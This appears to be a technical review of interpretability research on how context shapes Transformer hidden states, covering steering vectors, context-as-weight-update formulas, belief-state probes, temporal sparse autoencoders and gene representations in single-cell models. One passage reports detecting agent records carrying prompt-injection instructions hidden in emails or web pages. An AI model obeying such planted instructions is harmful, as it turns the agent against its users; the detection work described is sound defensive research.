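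Controlling for the current token also mattered when the researchers tried to recover the task vectors without task labels, by applying PCA and then grouping the results. This worked about as well as averaging if they controlled for the token first. Otherwise, the main components mixed task and token, and in one model the recovered vectors identified the most likely task only 51% of the time, compared with 99% with the control.

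Vectors calculated for familiar tasks may reveal little about new ones. Yan and colleagues trained additional models on three common tasks and many rare ones, then tested them on tasks that weren't in the training data. With enough rare tasks, the hidden states for new tasks were almost at right angles to the vectors for the common ones. Erasing the dimensions of the common task vectors from the Markov-chain model removed all the benefit of context on the common tasks, but only about 13% of it on new tasks.

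Some contexts have no short summary. In a fourth experiment, the sequences contained hidden strings of balanced brackets, so the model had to keep track of opening and closing brackets that were far apart. A few recent tokens and a running total of open brackets were not enough to reconstruct the hidden state. The total left 58 to 84% of the variance in hidden states unexplained, while the full series of brackets so far left only about 3%.

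The precise variance figures come from models with three tasks, and the dice and Markov-chain experiments used only six tokens. Yan and colleagues also tested 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as translating words or giving their opposites. As the number of examples in the prompt grew, the hidden states moved towards the vector for the right task, most clearly in the middle layers. Gemma-3-4B was an exception.

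In another test, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read up to 128 statements by one of three personas, the weight on that persona's vector rose from a third to 0.95. This shows that averaged vectors can track accumulating evidence in a real language model. It doesn't test whether the effects of context and token add, because the researchers always took the hidden state after the same cue, "Another statement about myself:".

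### Rewriting a context as a change of weights

Subtraction of means is an approximation that holds only when interaction is small. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the effect of context on a single token by following that token through one Transformer block.

Let $a$ be the output of the block's attention step for the current token without the context, and $a+\delta$ the output with it. The feed-forward network that follows begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix of weights, $W$. The aim is to find a change $\Delta W$ that gives the same result without the context as the original weights give with it:

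$$(W+\Delta W)\,a=W(a+\delta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W\,a=W\delta.$$

Many matrices meet this condition. The smallest one, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}.$$

Multiplying the matrix by $a$ gives $W\delta$, because $a^\top a=\|a\|^2$ cancels the denominator. Every later step of the network then receives the same input as before, so the output is also the same. This works whenever $a$ isn't zero. The matrix has *rank one*, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row, and it affects an input only through that input's component along $a$.

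Take $W$ to be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, with $a=(1,0)$ and $\delta=(0,1)$. Then

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+\Delta W)\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The changed weights turn (1,0) into (1,1), which is exactly $a+\delta$.

Real blocks need a second correction because they have a *skip connection*, which adds the vector from before the feed-forward network to the network's output. The context therefore also reaches the output by a route that bypasses $W$. In the example, this route carries (1,1) with the context and (1,0) without it. Dherin and colleagues add the difference, $\delta$, to the network's final bias, a constant vector in its output. Adding a vector this way is the same operation as steering.

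In December 2025, Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to any position in the sequence and any block, and to the usual arrangement in which a normalization step comes before the feed-forward network. They also corrected an early version of the skip-connection formula, which had left the token's own vector out of the network's input. If $f$ is the network's full input without the context and $g$ its full input with it, the general formula is

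$$\Delta W=\frac{W(g-f)f^\top}{\|f\|^2}.$$

Normalization makes the two corrections use different vectors. If it scales vectors to length 1, the inputs in the example become $f=(1,0)$ and $g=(0.71,0.71)$. The change of weights then depends on $g-f=(-0.29,0.71)$, while the correction for the skip connection still uses $(0,1)$.

Innocenti and Achour compare the full sequence with the last token on its own, even when the method is extended to other positions. The update at an earlier position therefore has to compensate for the difference between that position's token and the last token, as well as for context, so it can't be read as the effect of context alone.

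Many recent models have no bias vector to absorb the skip-connection term. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* that other weights can absorb it instead in models such as Gemma and Llama. In one test, they asked Gemma 3 1B to give a weather forecast for Mars as a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and recalculated the weights before each new token. With 32-bit numbers, the altered model always chose the same token as the original model with the prompt. With a less precise number format, the two agreed 87.5% of the time, or 100% with a more stable version of the update.

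This confirms the algebra, but the algebra would hold for any context and even for an untrained model. It also doesn't show where in the model context has its effect, since changing only the final layer could in theory reproduce that effect, as Goldwaser and colleagues note. They also caution that the equivalence doesn't mean a Transformer carries out such updates. Dherin and colleagues show that adding context tokens one by one produces updates that have the form of gradient descent, the usual method of training, but they acknowledge that any series of additive updates can be written this way.

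### Can one update serve every token?

A reusable description of a state should work for tokens other than the one it came from. The rank-one update generally doesn't. If it comes from a token with attention output $a$, its effect on another token with output $a'$ is

$$\Delta W\,a'=\frac{a\cdot a'}{\|a\|^2}\,W\delta.$$

Suppose the context adds the same $\delta=(0,1)$ to every token, which is the ideal case for subtracting means. Adding $\delta$ turns (2,0) into (2,1) and (0,1) into (0,2). But the update matrix calculated from (1,0) turns (2,0) into (2,2) and leaves (0,1) unchanged. Here $\delta$ can be reused for other tokens, but the matrix can't, because its formula includes the token it was calculated from.

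When $\delta$ itself varies between tokens, a different matrix can sometimes describe the context. Dherin and colleagues show this for *linear attention*, a simplified form without the softmax. If the tokens $y$ in the context have keys $k_y$ and values $v_y$, the shift for a token with query $q$ is

$$\delta=\sum_y v_y\,(k_y\cdot q)=Sq,\qquad S=\sum_y v_yk_y^\top.$$

The matrix $S$ depends only on the context. For example, if each word's vector serves as its query, key and value, "river" (0,2) gives

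$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix shifts "bank" (1,1) by (0,4) and leaves "money" (2,0) unchanged. A single description of the context can therefore give the correct shift for each word, even when the shifts differ.

This simple formula no longer holds with the softmax, because the weight on "river" then also depends on how well the word matches everything else in the context. In left-to-right models, the keys and values of all the context's tokens at every layer still describe the context's effect exactly. Later tokens can reuse these keys and values, but storing them takes more space as the context grows, and they don't summarise it. Dherin and colleagues suggest that no single fixed change of weights can represent a context exactly in a general Transformer block.

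An approximate change may be good enough. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, fitted one vector and one matrix to the shifts of many tokens. For shifts $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$, the single vector with the smallest squared error is their mean. This is a reason to make steering vectors by averaging differences, but opposite shifts still cancel. If a context lowers A by 4 and raises B by 4, the best single vector is zero.

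The matrix can do better, because its effect depends on the token. Mazzawi and colleagues choose the matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\|Ma_i-W\delta_i\|^2,$$

where $a_i$ is token $i$'s attention output without the instruction. If A has the output (1,0) and B has (0,1), one matrix can produce opposite shifts for them. The flexibility has a cost, though. When there are no more tokens than dimensions and their vectors are linearly independent, some matrix fits any set of shifts perfectly, including random ones. A good fit is therefore informative only if it carries over to new tokens.

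Mazzawi and colleagues tested such patches on Gemma 3 1B. They ran the model with and without an instruction on a set of examples, adjusted the weights layer by layer to reproduce the difference, and then removed the instruction:

| Task | Accuracy with the instruction | Accuracy with the patch instead |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
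| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up 32 invented facts | 100% | 91% |

Ten examples were enough for arithmetic. A patch can therefore replace a simple instruction across many inputs, even when every word needs a different answer, as in translation. This isn't guaranteed, since scores dropped sharply for capitals. We also can't tell from the scores how much the averaged vector contributed, because the patches combined it with the matrix.

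For the invented facts, accuracy fell considerably when the question was worded differently from the examples used to calculate the patch. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the structure of the prompts. The patch had stored the facts together with the form of the questions, whereas the model could answer either wording when given the original context.

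## Can learned methods recover the state that a context produces?

Other methods estimate the context's contribution from the hidden states, without labels for which instances share a context. Their success is hard to judge on ordinary text because there is no record of the state the model should be in. The clearest tests use artificial data, for which researchers can calculate that state.

### A belief about a coin

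Someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. The first lands heads (H) with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. An observer who sees only the tosses starts with a belief of 0.5 that it is the first coin. After one head, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9.$$

After a tail (T) the belief is 0.1, and if a head follows, it becomes

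$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=0.5.$$

The sequences H and TH end in the same token, but the next toss is heads with probability 0.82 after H and 0.5 after TH. A model that predicts well therefore needs two representations of the final H. But H and HTH both give a belief of 0.9, so the model can treat these two contexts alike.

In a *hidden Markov process*, the hidden state can also change after each token. Let $M_x$ be a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, produces token $x$ and moves to state $j$. If the row vector $b$ lists the current belief in each state, the belief after token $x$ is

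$$b'=\frac{b\,M_x}{b\,M_x\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new beliefs sum to 1. For the coin, $M_H$ has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.9, 0.1).

Now suppose that someone swaps the coins with probability 0.2 after every toss. The belief that the first coin comes next is 0.74 after H, 0.66 after TH and 0.34 after HT. Recent tosses count for more, so a tally of heads and tails no longer determines the belief.

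### Reading beliefs from hidden states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether Transformers represent such beliefs. They trained a small Transformer on sequences from Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief about Mess3 is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about a different state. The beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal inside the triangle.

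The model received only the tokens. For every input, the researchers calculated the correct belief $b$, recorded the model's hidden state $h$ (64 numbers), and fitted a linear regression $b\approx Wh+c$. For the last layer, the regression closely reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle, so it can't produce the fractal from just any set of hidden states.

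In Mess3, beliefs and next-token predictions contain much the same information, so a probe that appears to recover the belief may only be recovering the prediction. The fixed coin has the same problem. If $b$ is the belief in the first coin, the probability of heads is $0.1+0.8b$, so a probe that recovers the prediction also recovers the belief.

To separate beliefs from next-token predictions, Shai and colleagues used a process that produces two random bits and then a third, which is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the model's representations followed the distances between correct beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) much more closely than those between next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$). The model therefore kept distinctions that would matter only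 for later tokens. But the regression recovered these beliefs only from the concatenated hidden states of all layers, so a method that examines one layer could miss a state that the model represents.

These processes had three to five hidden states, and the study didn't test how the model updates its belief state. Shai and colleagues also note that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a model's hidden state has.

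A model could use fewer dimensions by tracking independent states separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. Tracking the processes separately takes 10 dimensions, compared with 242 for tracking them jointly. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the model's hidden states, and its beliefs about the five processes lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The model roughly kept this arrangement even when random tokens replaced 20% of the originals, although the best predictions then require more than separate beliefs. If large language models do the same, a projection could isolate one state from the others, but the evidence so far comes from small models and synthetic sequences.

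### Tests closer to natural text

A pretrained model can also infer a hidden state that researchers control. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its predictions closely matched the mean and spread of the list. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, the predicted mean soon followed, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. The model's state therefore depended on the old context for some time after the change.

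The hidden states for different means lay along a curve. To steer the mean from 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues added half the difference between the average hidden states for 300 and 700. The predictions reached 500, but their spread was much too wide. Moving the hidden state along the curve kept the spread closer to the target. A straight line between two points on a curve generally leaves the curve. For example, (1,0) and (0,1) lie on a circle of radius 1, but their midpoint is only 0.71 from the centre.

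Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer to ordinary language. A Gemma 2 model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The active direction was the hidden state. It stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea trained a small Transformer on the documents and compared a probe's readings with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew the ring and the steered model's probabilities:

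| Model trained on | $R^2$ with the ideal beliefs | Correct state |
|---|---|---|
| Text steered around the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Text steered by the same directions, with jumps to any state | 0.41 | 52% |
| Ideal observer | 1 | 76.2% |

The first model tracks the planted state, but most of its score doesn't depend on the ring, since the second model, which was never exposed to one, did almost as well on the same documents. The two models did equally well up to the first change of state in each document, where information about the ring doesn't help.

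Jerpelea then averaged the first model's hidden states for each of the eight states, and the plotted averages formed a ring in the right order. The ring was partly an artefact. Just after a change, hidden states may still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour, so averaging pulls neighbours together. (Arditi's explanation of the grid in graph tracing relies on the same kind of mixing.) When Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first change, the ring disappeared from the plot. A search in other dimensions still found a ring that explained 38% of the variance between the averages, and the true order fitted better than all 2,519 alternatives. In both control models, the true order did not stand out from the alternatives.

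The evidence is much weaker without a planted state. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma 2 9B for groups of SAE features that might jointly represent a belief about three or more states. If a group does, its mixture of features should predict the next token better than any single feature can. Of 13 promising groups, five passed this test on at least one of two sets of inputs, while none of three randomly assembled groups did. But three random groups are too few for a comparison, because even if they were as likely to pass as the promising ones, all five passes would fall among the 13 promising groups 29% of the time.

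### What a sparse autoencoder assumes about time

An SAE needs no answer key. It takes hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_T$ from a text and looks for a dictionary $D$ and feature strengths $z_t$ that minimise

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\|h_t-Dz_t\|^2+\lambda R(z_t)\Bigr).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many features, and $R$ is often the sum of the features' strengths. Some versions instead cap the number of active features.

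Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this objective is badly suited to language. Minimising it is equivalent to finding the most probable feature strengths under a prior proportional to

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}.$$

The prior is a product with one factor per token, so it treats features at different tokens as independent. A "finance" feature with strength 1 at four tokens has the same penalty whether those tokens are consecutive or scattered. The prior is also the same at every position, so it doesn't allow for more features late in a text than at the start.

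Hidden states don't fit these assumptions. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe them rose steadily with position in the text, and that the correlations between them changed too. A combination of the previous 500 hidden states could reproduce up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Part of this is expected by chance, since 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance of a random vector in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B.

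If a sparse autoencoder can activate fewer features at once than the number of dimensions in which hidden states vary locally, it must switch between sets of features even for similar hidden states. A smooth change in the hidden state can then look like a series of unrelated features.

The training objective assumes independence, but the learned features don't have to behave independently. Each hidden state already reflects its context, so ordinary SAE features can also persist. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured how much hidden states still pointed along a feature's direction after the feature had been active. This signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents. Standard SAEs therefore capture some lasting context, but their training doesn't separate it from features of the current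 word, such as the sense-blind ones found in GPT-2.

### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues propose *Temporal Feature Analysis*, which divides each hidden state into a part predictable from context and a new part. It has four steps:

1. Compare every hidden state with the dictionary's directions to get a preliminary list of feature strengths.
2. Use attention to take a weighted average over the earlier tokens' lists. The current hidden state supplies the query, so it determines the weights. The result is the predictable code, $z_t^{\text{pred}}$.
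3. Subtract the predictable part, $Dz_t^{\text{pred}}$, from the hidden state and run an ordinary SAE on the remainder to get the new code, $z_t^{\text{new}}$.
4. Add the two parts to reconstruct the hidden state, and train the whole system to reduce the error.

The training objective is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\|h_t-D(z_t^{\text{pred}}+z_t^{\text{new}})\|^2+\lambda R(z_t^{\text{new}})\Bigr).$$

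Only the new code has to be sparse, so the predictable code can use as many features as the context requires.

The name "predictable" is slightly misleading because step 2 uses the current hidden state. The predictable part is what the past can help reconstruct once the present is known. Suppose the earlier states are (2,1) and (2,−1), and dot products set the weights, as in the simplified attention rule. If the current state is (2,3), the scores are 7 and 1, so nearly all the weight falls on the first earlier state and the predictable part is about (2,1). If the current state is (2,−3), the predictable part is about (2,−1). A true forecast would be the same in both cases because it would use only the earlier states.

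Lubana and colleagues trained the method on a billion tokens of Gemma 2 2B's activity. It reconstructed hidden states about as well as the best standard SAE, explaining 73 to 79% of the variance in stories, web text and code, compared with 72 to 79%. They also divided the variation of hidden states over time into slow and fast halves, and measured how similar each code was to each half:

| | Standard SAEs | Predictable code | New code |
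|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to slow variation | 0.35–0.37 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Similarity to fast variation | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Twisting of the path through a conversation | 25–30 | about 2 | 25–30 |
| Variance explained by this part alone | 60–79% | 11–17% | 64–66% |

The predictable code follows slower changes. In 50 stories written by GPT-5, it was more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. In chats, it separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. Standard SAEs showed these patterns only weakly.

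Averaging over earlier tokens smooths almost any path, so the smoothness in the table is less surprising than it looks. A plain running average of the hidden states would be a useful comparison. In the last row, the predictable part makes up about three-quarters of the reconstruction's size but explains little of the variance. A constant vector shared by all hidden states would also produce this pattern, so some of the "context" may just be anisotropy.

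Lubana and colleagues also tested garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. The predictable code gave similar results for these sentences and for clear versions such as "The sailors man the boat", whereas the SAE codes differed a lot between the two. The researchers interpret this stability as evidence that the predictable code captures the correct structure, but a code insensitive to the ambiguity would be just as stable.

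In graph tracing, the predictable code showed the hidden grid clearly, while the other codes showed only part of it. But averaging over earlier tokens could produce the same pattern, much as Arditi's mixing did. An intervention gave better evidence. Replacing the last word's representation with another word's predictable code changed the model's predictions as expected for four of nine words, and no other code had this effect.

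When the method was applied to Llama models, training often failed because the new part suddenly took over the reconstruction, until the researchers changed how they limited active features. The new part still came to dominate in a late layer. Luo and colleagues report that the attention module adds about a billion parameters, and that the method reconstructs hidden states less accurately than their own method for an equivalent budget.

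### Other ways to find lasting features

(The conference version of *Priors in time* uses the name "Temporal SAE" for Temporal Feature Analysis, but the name more often refers to the following method.) Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep an ordinary SAE and reserve 20% of its features for lasting information. During training, an extra term rewards these features for being similar at neighbouring tokens and different in unrelated texts. With $z_t^{(i)}$ for the reserved features at token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ for cosine similarity, half of that term is

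$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_{j}\exp s(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)})},$$

and the other half reverses the roles of the two tokens. The comparison with other texts keeps the features from becoming constant. In a batch of two texts, constant features give a loss of 0.69. Features with a similarity of 1 within a text and 0 between texts reduce it to 0.31.

On Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 75% of the variance in hidden states, compared with 75 to 76% for standard SAEs. Probes on its features were better at identifying a passage's subject and which exam question a token came from, and little or no worse at identifying parts of speech. Steering with the reserved features gave a better balance between changing the topic and keeping the text coherent. In texts spliced from unrelated passages, some features stayed active after their passage had ended. Bhalla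 and colleagues suggest that the model itself may retain the old context.

The choice of training pairs affects which information the method captures as lasting. When Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random earlier token instead of its neighbour, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 percentage points, while accuracy at identifying parts of speech fell by 10.

Luo and colleagues object that both temporal methods fix in advance which part of the dictionary should hold context. When they trained a Temporal SAE on Pythia-160M, the features reserved for context changed more abruptly than the others (0.18 against 0.11, where lower is smoother). Bhalla and colleagues had found the opposite (0.09 against 0.17). The two studies' results agreed on Gemma 2 2B.

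Their alternative, the Persistent SAE, learns how long each feature should last. If $a_t$ is a feature's activity at token $t$, the SAE reconstructs the hidden state from an accumulated value

$$m_t=\lambda m_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)a_t,$$

where $\lambda$ is learned separately for each feature. A feature with $\lambda=0.9$ loses half its value in about 7 tokens, and one with $\lambda=0.99$ in about 69. Most features turned out to be fast. The slowest few carried most of the information about a passage's subject, nearly as much as features selected with the help of subject labels.

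In another test, Gemma 2 2B processed records of an AI agent's work, some of which contained malicious instructions hidden in an email or web page. The slow features still distinguished these records from the rest hundreds of tokens after the instructions, when the performance of standard SAE features had fallen towards chance.

However, the SAE stores the accumulated values itself, so they can preserve a signal after the language model's hidden states have lost it. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model is still in the corresponding state. For this reason, Luo and colleagues also steered the model's hidden states along the slow features' directions. This changed the model's answer about whether an attack had occurred more consistently than steering with other features did, which is better evidence that the model can use those directions.

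A fourth approach gives the SAE a whole passage at once. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averaged Qwen3.5-9B's hidden states over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. One SAE reconstructed this average, and another predicted the average of the neighbouring passage. The model processed the two passages separately, so the prediction couldn't draw on the target, unlike in Temporal Feature Analysis.

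The second SAE was better at matching passages from the same document when they shared few words. Its top five matches included the right passage 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a Temporal SAE. The first was better at detecting when a chain of reasoning changes course. After Wang and colleagues removed cue words such as "wait", the first SAE detected 66% of these cases, while the Temporal SAE and a standard SAE detected less than 5%. However, a passage average can't show at which token the state changed.

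### Checking an extracted state

A probe may seem to find a state when it has only learned to recognise particular words or documents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for word memorisation. Researchers give each word a random label, the same wherever it occurs, and train a second probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the second probe can succeed only by memorising words. The difference between the two probes' accuracies is called *selectivity*. If the probes score 95% on the real task and 90% on the random labels, selectivity is only 5 points.

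The equivalent for states is to give each document a random label. Tokens from one document have similar hidden states, so a probe trained on some of them may label the rest correctly just by recognising the document. This should be especially easy with Temporal SAE features, because their training rewards similarity within a text and difference between texts. To show that features represent a subject, researchers therefore need to test the probe on whole documents it hasn't seen, preferably from a different source.

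Even on new documents, a probe may be able to infer much of the state from the current word alone. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures what a representation adds to a baseline. Researchers train one probe on only the baseline, such as the word's static embedding, and another on both the baseline and the hidden state. Only the second probe's improvement over the first counts as evidence that the hidden state contains information beyond the baseline.

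In the coin example, the correct belief in the first coin after two tosses is 0.99 for HH, 0.5 for HT and TH, and 0.01 for TT. If a probe is given only the last toss, its best predictions are 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails. These predictions already explain 82% of the variance in the correct beliefs, and only the remaining 18% depends on the first toss. A probe with an $R^2$ of 0.82 would therefore provide no evidence that the model uses context.

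### Predictable from context, or caused by the state?

Many things persist through a text besides the state a researcher is studying, including its author, language, format and recurring words. Suppose that all the legal documents in a collection are British and all the recipes are American. Subject and spelling would then always change together, and a method that looks for lasting features would find both. Separating them would require documents from outside the collection, such as American legal texts.

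A state can also change abruptly. If someone swaps the coins, the tosses that reveal the swap are surprising given the earlier ones. Temporal Feature Analysis might then assign the most informative evidence about the current coin to the new part, while the predictable part still reflects the old coin. The same could happen when a user's message gives a model a new role. Slow features suit states that last, so a researcher has to know in advance that the state of interest will last.

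Random assignment deals with the first problem. Jerpelea chose the sequence of hidden states before the Gemma model wrote each document, so the author, topic or opening words couldn't have determined it. With natural text, researchers can approximate this by placing the same passage after different randomly chosen instructions. If the hidden states in the passage then differ systematically, the instructions caused the difference. Researchers still have to separate the effect of the intended state from the effect of the instructions' wording, for example by wording the instruction for each state in several ways.

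Interventions on an extracted state also need a control. Levinson steered Gemma towards the states that each group of features seemed to represent and had another model judge whether the text changed as intended. The best group scored 0.419, but one of the random control groups scored 0.358, higher than seven of the eight real groups tested.

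## What is hidden when gene representations are averaged across cells?

Biologists already sort cells into types, so researchers studying cell models often know which state a context represents. These models are therefore good for testing what averaging over contexts hides.

Nearly every cell in the body contains the same genes, but different types of cell activate different ones. A cell copies its active genes into RNA, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts each gene's copies in thousands of individual cells. *Single-cell foundation models* (Baek, Song and Lee, 2025) describes how models of these data treat a cell as a sentence and its genes as the words. Each gene is a token, and its context is everything else the model receives about the same cell.

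Suppose a gene is active in both a B cell (an immune cell that makes antibodies) and a lung cell. The model gives it a different vector in each, because it appears among immune genes in the B cell and among genes that lung cells need in the lung cell. Most of these models learn by filling in blanks, much as BERT does. For example, the model in *Towards a knowledge-enhanced single-cell foundation model* (2026) receives the names of all the genes, but the activity of 30% of them is hidden, and it predicts those values from the rest.

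### How Geneformer and scGPT encode activity

The genes in a cell aren't ordered like the words in a sentence, and a gene can be active to any degree, whereas a word is either present or absent. Two widely used models, Geneformer and scGPT, account for this in different ways.

Geneformer divides each gene's activity by that gene's median in the training data, then sorts the genes from highest to lowest. Suppose a cell has 100 copies of gene A, whose median is 200, and 10 copies of gene B, whose median is 2. Their scores are 0.5 and 5, so B comes first even though A has ten times as many copies. This moves the genes that make a cell unusual toward the front of the list. It also discards the size of the differences, since the order would be the same if A scored 4.9.

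scGPT keeps a value for each gene. According to Baek and colleagues, it sorts the values into bins, although *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) describes them as continuous. The model has one embedding for the gene's identity and another for its activity, as *Central Dogma Transformer* (2026) explains.

In the language models, a word's input vector is the same in every context, apart from its position, whereas in scGPT a gene's input vector also depends on the gene's own activity in the cell. If $a$ is that activity and $c$ is the rest of the cell, the hidden state of gene $g$ is $h(g,a,c)$. A difference in $h$ between two cells may therefore mean only that the gene is more active in one of them, and averaging over cells removes the effects of $a$ and $c$ together.

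### Why researchers average over cells

One reason for averaging is that reference databases usually have one entry per gene, or per pair of genes, whatever the cell type, so a model is easiest to compare with them when it has one vector per gene. Averaging also reduces the amount of data. In the sparse autoencoder study, 2,000 cells gave about 4 million hidden states at each layer of Geneformer. Finally, single-cell measurements are noisy and often miss active genes, so an average over many cells is more stable than a vector from one.

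Baek and colleagues compare averaging gene representations across cells to "pseudobulk" analysis, in which biologists combine measurements from many cells. They warn that averaging over a mixed population blends contexts and makes genes active in only a few cells look more generic than they are.

What an average hides depends on which cells it includes. Suppose a gene is active in only 100 of 1,000 cells, all of them B cells. Its vector is (2,1) in those cells and (0,1) in the rest, so the average over all the cells is (0.2,1). This average has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the inactive vector and only 0.61 with the active one, so it mostly represents the cells where the gene is inactive.

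Averaging only over the cells where the gene is active gives (2,1), which is not generic. But each gene's average then covers a different set of cells. Two genes that are active only in B cells may get similar averages because both contain the B-cell context, even if the genes have unrelated functions. This second problem applies to Geneformer in particular, because a gene has no token in cells where it is left out of the model's input.

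### A map of averaged genes in scGPT

In *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations*, Kendiukhov (2026) ran scGPT on immune cells from Tabula Sapiens, a public atlas of human cells, and averaged each gene's hidden states over all the cells at each of the model's 12 layers. Two AI agents then proposed and tested 183 hypotheses about how these averaged vectors were arranged.

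The direction with the most variance separated genes for secreted proteins from genes for proteins that stay inside the cell. Genes whose proteins bind to each other tended to lie close together along the second direction. Marker genes, whose activity identifies a cell type, were closer to markers of the same type than to markers of other types, with an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.488 for random groups of other genes. Kendiukhov didn't correct for the total number of hypotheses, so some of the weaker results may be due to chance.

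The study also reports that the vectors become concentrated along very few directions in later layers. Part of this comes from empty positions. The matrix of averages has 4,803 rows, but only 2,039 contain a vector other than zero. The rest are unused input slots. A smaller matrix, with 195 named genes and no empty rows, gives lower figures:

| Share of variance along the largest direction | All 4,803 positions | 195 named genes |
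|---|---|---|
| First layer | 53.7% | 19% |
| Last layer | 93.4% | 77% |

A small example shows how zeros can do this. If two genes are at (3,1) and (3,−1), all the variance between them is in the second coordinate. Adding two empty positions at (0,0) moves the mean to (1.5,0) and puts 82% of the variance in the first coordinate, which only separates genes from empty positions. The effect grows when the gene vectors point in similar directions, as they do in an anisotropic model.

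The concentration remains without the zeros, with the share still rising from 19% to 77%, but it is less extreme. One measure of the number of directions in use falls from 23.6 to 1.6 on the full matrix, while a related measure falls from 58 to 9.5 on the named genes.

Kendiukhov checked the full matrix by shuffling the values within each dimension, which raised the number of directions in the last layer to 28.9. This check can't rule out an effect of the empty positions, because shuffling also scatters their zeros among the real genes.

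### Do the averages depend on which cells are sampled?

Kendiukhov repeated the averaging with different random samples of cells and compared the results by centered kernel alignment. This measure is 1 if two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities between genes, and near 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Agreement fell from 0.979 at the first layer to 0.779 at the last, dropping most steeply at the end.

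The model was the same each time, so the choice of cells must account for the difference. If a gene's vectors vary more between cells in later layers, as word vectors do between sentences, their average will also vary more between samples. Kendiukhov likewise suggests that late layers develop more input-specific features. However, the single dominant direction may strongly influence the figures for late layers, because this kind of comparison gives more weight to directions with more variance.

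Averages from larger samples of cells would probably agree better with each other, but they still wouldn't be representative, just as an average over all uses of a word with two distinct senses wouldn't be.

In scGPT's averaged vectors, the genes nearest to the mean of seven B-cell markers included far more B-cell markers than chance would predict. In Geneformer's static vectors, which do not depend on the cell, none of the ten nearest genes was a B-cell marker. Kendiukhov concludes that this grouping of B-cell markers requires contextual processing.

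That may be right, but the comparison changes the model as well as the context. scGPT's own static vectors would be a better control and are easy to get. *Central Dogma Transformer* extracts them by giving scGPT's embedding layer a gene's identity without any activity value. It would also help to know how much of the B-cell structure arises because genes active in the same cells share a context.

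Another of Kendiukhov's tests suggests that such sharing matters. Some genes encode *transcription factors*, proteins that switch other genes on or off. In the second to fourth directions, transcription factors and their targets were no closer than other pairs once the analysis accounted for how strongly their activities correlate across cells. In the fifth to seventh directions, some of this extra closeness remained at the first layer.

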